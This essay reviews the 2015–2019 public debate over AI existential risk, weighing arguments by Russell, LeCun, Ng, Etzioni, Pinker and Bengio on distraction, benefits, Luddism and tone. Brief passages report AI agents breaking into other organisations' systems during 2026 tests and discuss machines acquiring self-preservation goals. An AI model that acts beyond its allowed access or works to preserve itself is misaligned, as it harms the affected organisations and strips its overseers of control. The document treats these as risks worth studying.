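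Some evidence suggests that talk of catastrophe does not distract from present harms. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued in a speech in London that a faulty algorithm that cuts off an old man's health care is existential for him. She also announced that ten foundations would spend more than $200 million on AI in the public interest, including workers' rights and democracy. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, and pointed out that he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, several of them about present harms such as faked images and recordings.

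The critics' best example may be Britain's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of alarm about AI in 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which is a loss for people who study bias. But the institute also gained a team working on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse, so its new priorities reflected concern about crime and national security at least as much as fear of extinction.

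Alarm about catastrophe may also help other causes. An essay in Noema calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" but accepts that discussing it draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, though its authors worry that such an emotive subject could backfire. Nobody has measured how the two effects balance. The claim that talk of catastrophe takes attention from present harms is therefore unproven for institutions, and mostly wrong for individuals over the short periods that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

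### Do the warnings ignore AI's benefits?

Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions "often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, went further in a live broadcast in July 2017, calling people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible". He said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Elon Musk answered on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". According to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017), Zuckerberg then mentioned, apparently in reply, that a Facebook AI paper had won an award.

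Russell thought Zuckerberg had the argument backwards, and asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He argued that nobody would build AI if it had no benefits, so there would be no risk to discuss, and that there will be no benefits if people fail to control the risk. His example was nuclear power, which several countries abandoned or planned to abandon after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl.

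The second half of Russell's argument is too strong, since people already get plenty of benefit from AI systems although nobody has solved the control problem. The nuclear example also partly supports his opponents. Russell was right that accidents can destroy an industry, but fear of a technology can also kill people. Investigators have attributed no deaths to radiation from Three Mile Island, while Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's retreat from nuclear power caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors.

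Whether caution is worth the lost benefits depends on the size of the risk. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, slightly fewer than are lost on the world's roads, and safety work delays it by one year. A million people would die because of the delay. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more expected lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. For someone who starts at 5%, like the median researcher in the surveys, a fall to 4.98% is enough. By Ng's estimate, even removing the risk entirely would save only 800 expected lives, so he should reject the delay. Zuckerberg's point about safer cars is therefore a good argument only for people who already think the risk is tiny.

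### Luddites, and an award for them

Etzioni also compared the fear of AI to that of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. He said that people who do not know what a technology will do to them let their "fearful minds fill in the details". Russell called this an ad hominem argument and answered with a list of people who had raised concerns about AI, including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky. They were clearly not ignorant of computers, although well-informed people can also be wrong.

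The comparison was also poor because the Luddites' worry was much closer to Ng's about jobs than to Russell's about losing control of machines. The English Luddites of the 1810s were skilled textile workers who broke machines because they thought their employers were using the machines to cut wages and replace craftsmen.

ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, had already accused some panellists of Luddism at the ITIF panel of June 2015, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*. Nate Soares, one of the two most worried speakers, said he was not calling for anyone to stop doing AI. He wanted more work on making machines conform to human goals, which got very little time compared with the billions of dollars spent on making them more capable. Ronald Arkin did not think researchers could handle the matter alone. "We are an arrogant crew", he said of roboticists, and he later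 suggested that applicants for government research grants should describe the social implications of their work. Manuela Veloso pointed out that every new technology, even a hair dryer, carries some danger.

That December ITIF (2015) published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award and invited the public to vote for the worst. The nominees included the state of Wyoming, for restricting citizen science, and the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels. "Alarmists" about an AI apocalypse won in January 2016 with 27% of the vote. ITIF (2016) said the alarm distracted people from AI's benefits and could discourage investment. Atkinson conceded that hardly anyone was investing more in AI than Musk, and that Musk and Stephen Hawking were not personally Luddites, but he thought they had given "aid and comfort" to people who were.

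The same list included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots," so Russell belonged to two of its ten groups. One group was listed for worrying about the distant future, and the other for worrying about a weapon that LeCun and Zador considered a real and likely danger. ITIF wanted less alarm about both, which was almost the reverse of LeCun and Zador's complaint.

Russell and others replied in a statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. "This is not Luddism, but common sense", they wrote, and pointed out that AI was attracting more investment than ever. One of their examples was OpenAI, which Musk and others had founded a month earlier with pledges of a billion dollars. OpenAI later said that it had raised only about $130 million in donations, so the example was weaker than it looked, but they were right that investment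 was rising. It has grown enormously since 2016, and Atkinson's fear that doomsday talk would cut off funding has not come true.

If anything, the warnings attracted money. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer way to develop advanced AI, and it became one of the companies advancing the technology fastest. This outcome is awkward for Atkinson, and probably more so for Russell, who wanted the field to change its methods before it sped up.

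### Pinker's culture of safety

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argued that advanced societies have become obsessed with safety. Deaths from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker complained that people who fear AI write as if this had never happened, and as if engineers would one day "hand total control of the physical world to untested machines".

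Russell answered that the same safety culture had produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming. He added that when it works, it consists of people pointing out how things might fail and finding ways to prevent those failures, which was what he was doing. Chernobyl is an unfair example, because Pinker was talking about open societies and the Soviet Union was not one. But Russell's second point is right, because Pinker can't rely on a culture of safety to deal with AI while telling the people who practise it to stop complaining.

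Pinker's own explanation of how technology became safer also limits his argument. He wrote that engineers and governments used "feedback from accident statistics". Those statistics exist because thousands of people died in separate accidents and survivors could count the deaths, so the method is little help against a disaster that happens once. He also assumed that testing comes before the danger, but in the break-ins of 2026 the AI agents entered other organisations' systems during the tests.

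### The tone, and what it cost

Both sides often explained their opponents' beliefs instead of answering them. Etzioni blamed fear, Ng blamed public relations and Russell blamed tribalism. Etzioni apologised for quoting the anonymous fellow who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" whose institute existed to find threats to humanity, a remark that BioEdge reprinted. The insult is partly reasonable, since people whose job is to look for dangers will tend to find them, but those who build AI for a living have a reason not to, so guesses about motive favour neither side.

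Russell closed his October 2019 article by asking for an end to "tribal name-calling". Earlier in the article, he accused the field of "various forms of denial" and said that some researchers' arguments "hardly merit refutation". One of those arguments was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. That argument is bad, but none of his four main opponents relied on it.

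*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the Facebook thread where the damage is easiest to see. LeCun interrupted his case for safeguards to complain about Russell's Vanity Fair interview, and pasted in what he called "the juicy bit". Russell answered Zador's idea of armed protector robots with a joke about the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, and Bengio had to guess at the argument behind it. Russell then wrote that the dangerous behaviour had nothing to do with building in emotions, and that arguing about emotions was "completely missing the point". LeCun replied that it was "completely missing the point" to claim that survival emotions would inevitably make machines dangerous, though Russell had just denied making that claim.

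Pinker and Russell had a better discussion when they had more time and a host. In June 2020 they talked for nearly two hours on a podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), and did not reach the existential threat until after the first hour. By then they had agreed that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Pinker had used that idea to argue that an intelligent machine need not seek power, and Russell to argue that it need not share human goals. Both conclusions follow, so their disagreement was about which goals engineers would give machines.

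### Did anyone change their mind?

There is no public record of Russell, LeCun, Ng, Etzioni or Zador giving up a main position between 2015 and 2019, though they made smaller concessions. In his 2016 response, Etzioni listed three points on which he, Dafoe and Russell seemed to agree, starting with the need to avoid personal attacks. Zador, who had called killer robots a distraction, conceded in the thread that they might be a metaphor for all the frightening results of a powerful technology. LeCun listed points that everyone might accept.

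Bengio changed his view the most, though mostly after these debates. In May 2026 he warned that companies might cause human extinction by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Russell had made a similar argument to LeCun in 2019. Bengio says he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT's release, so seeing a working system seems to have influenced him more than the debate did.

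One reader of Ben Pace's transcript of the thread commented that it had made them think most of the danger would come from subtle failures of alignment, because people would notice the obvious ones. That reader was still worried about AI but had accepted part of LeCun's case.
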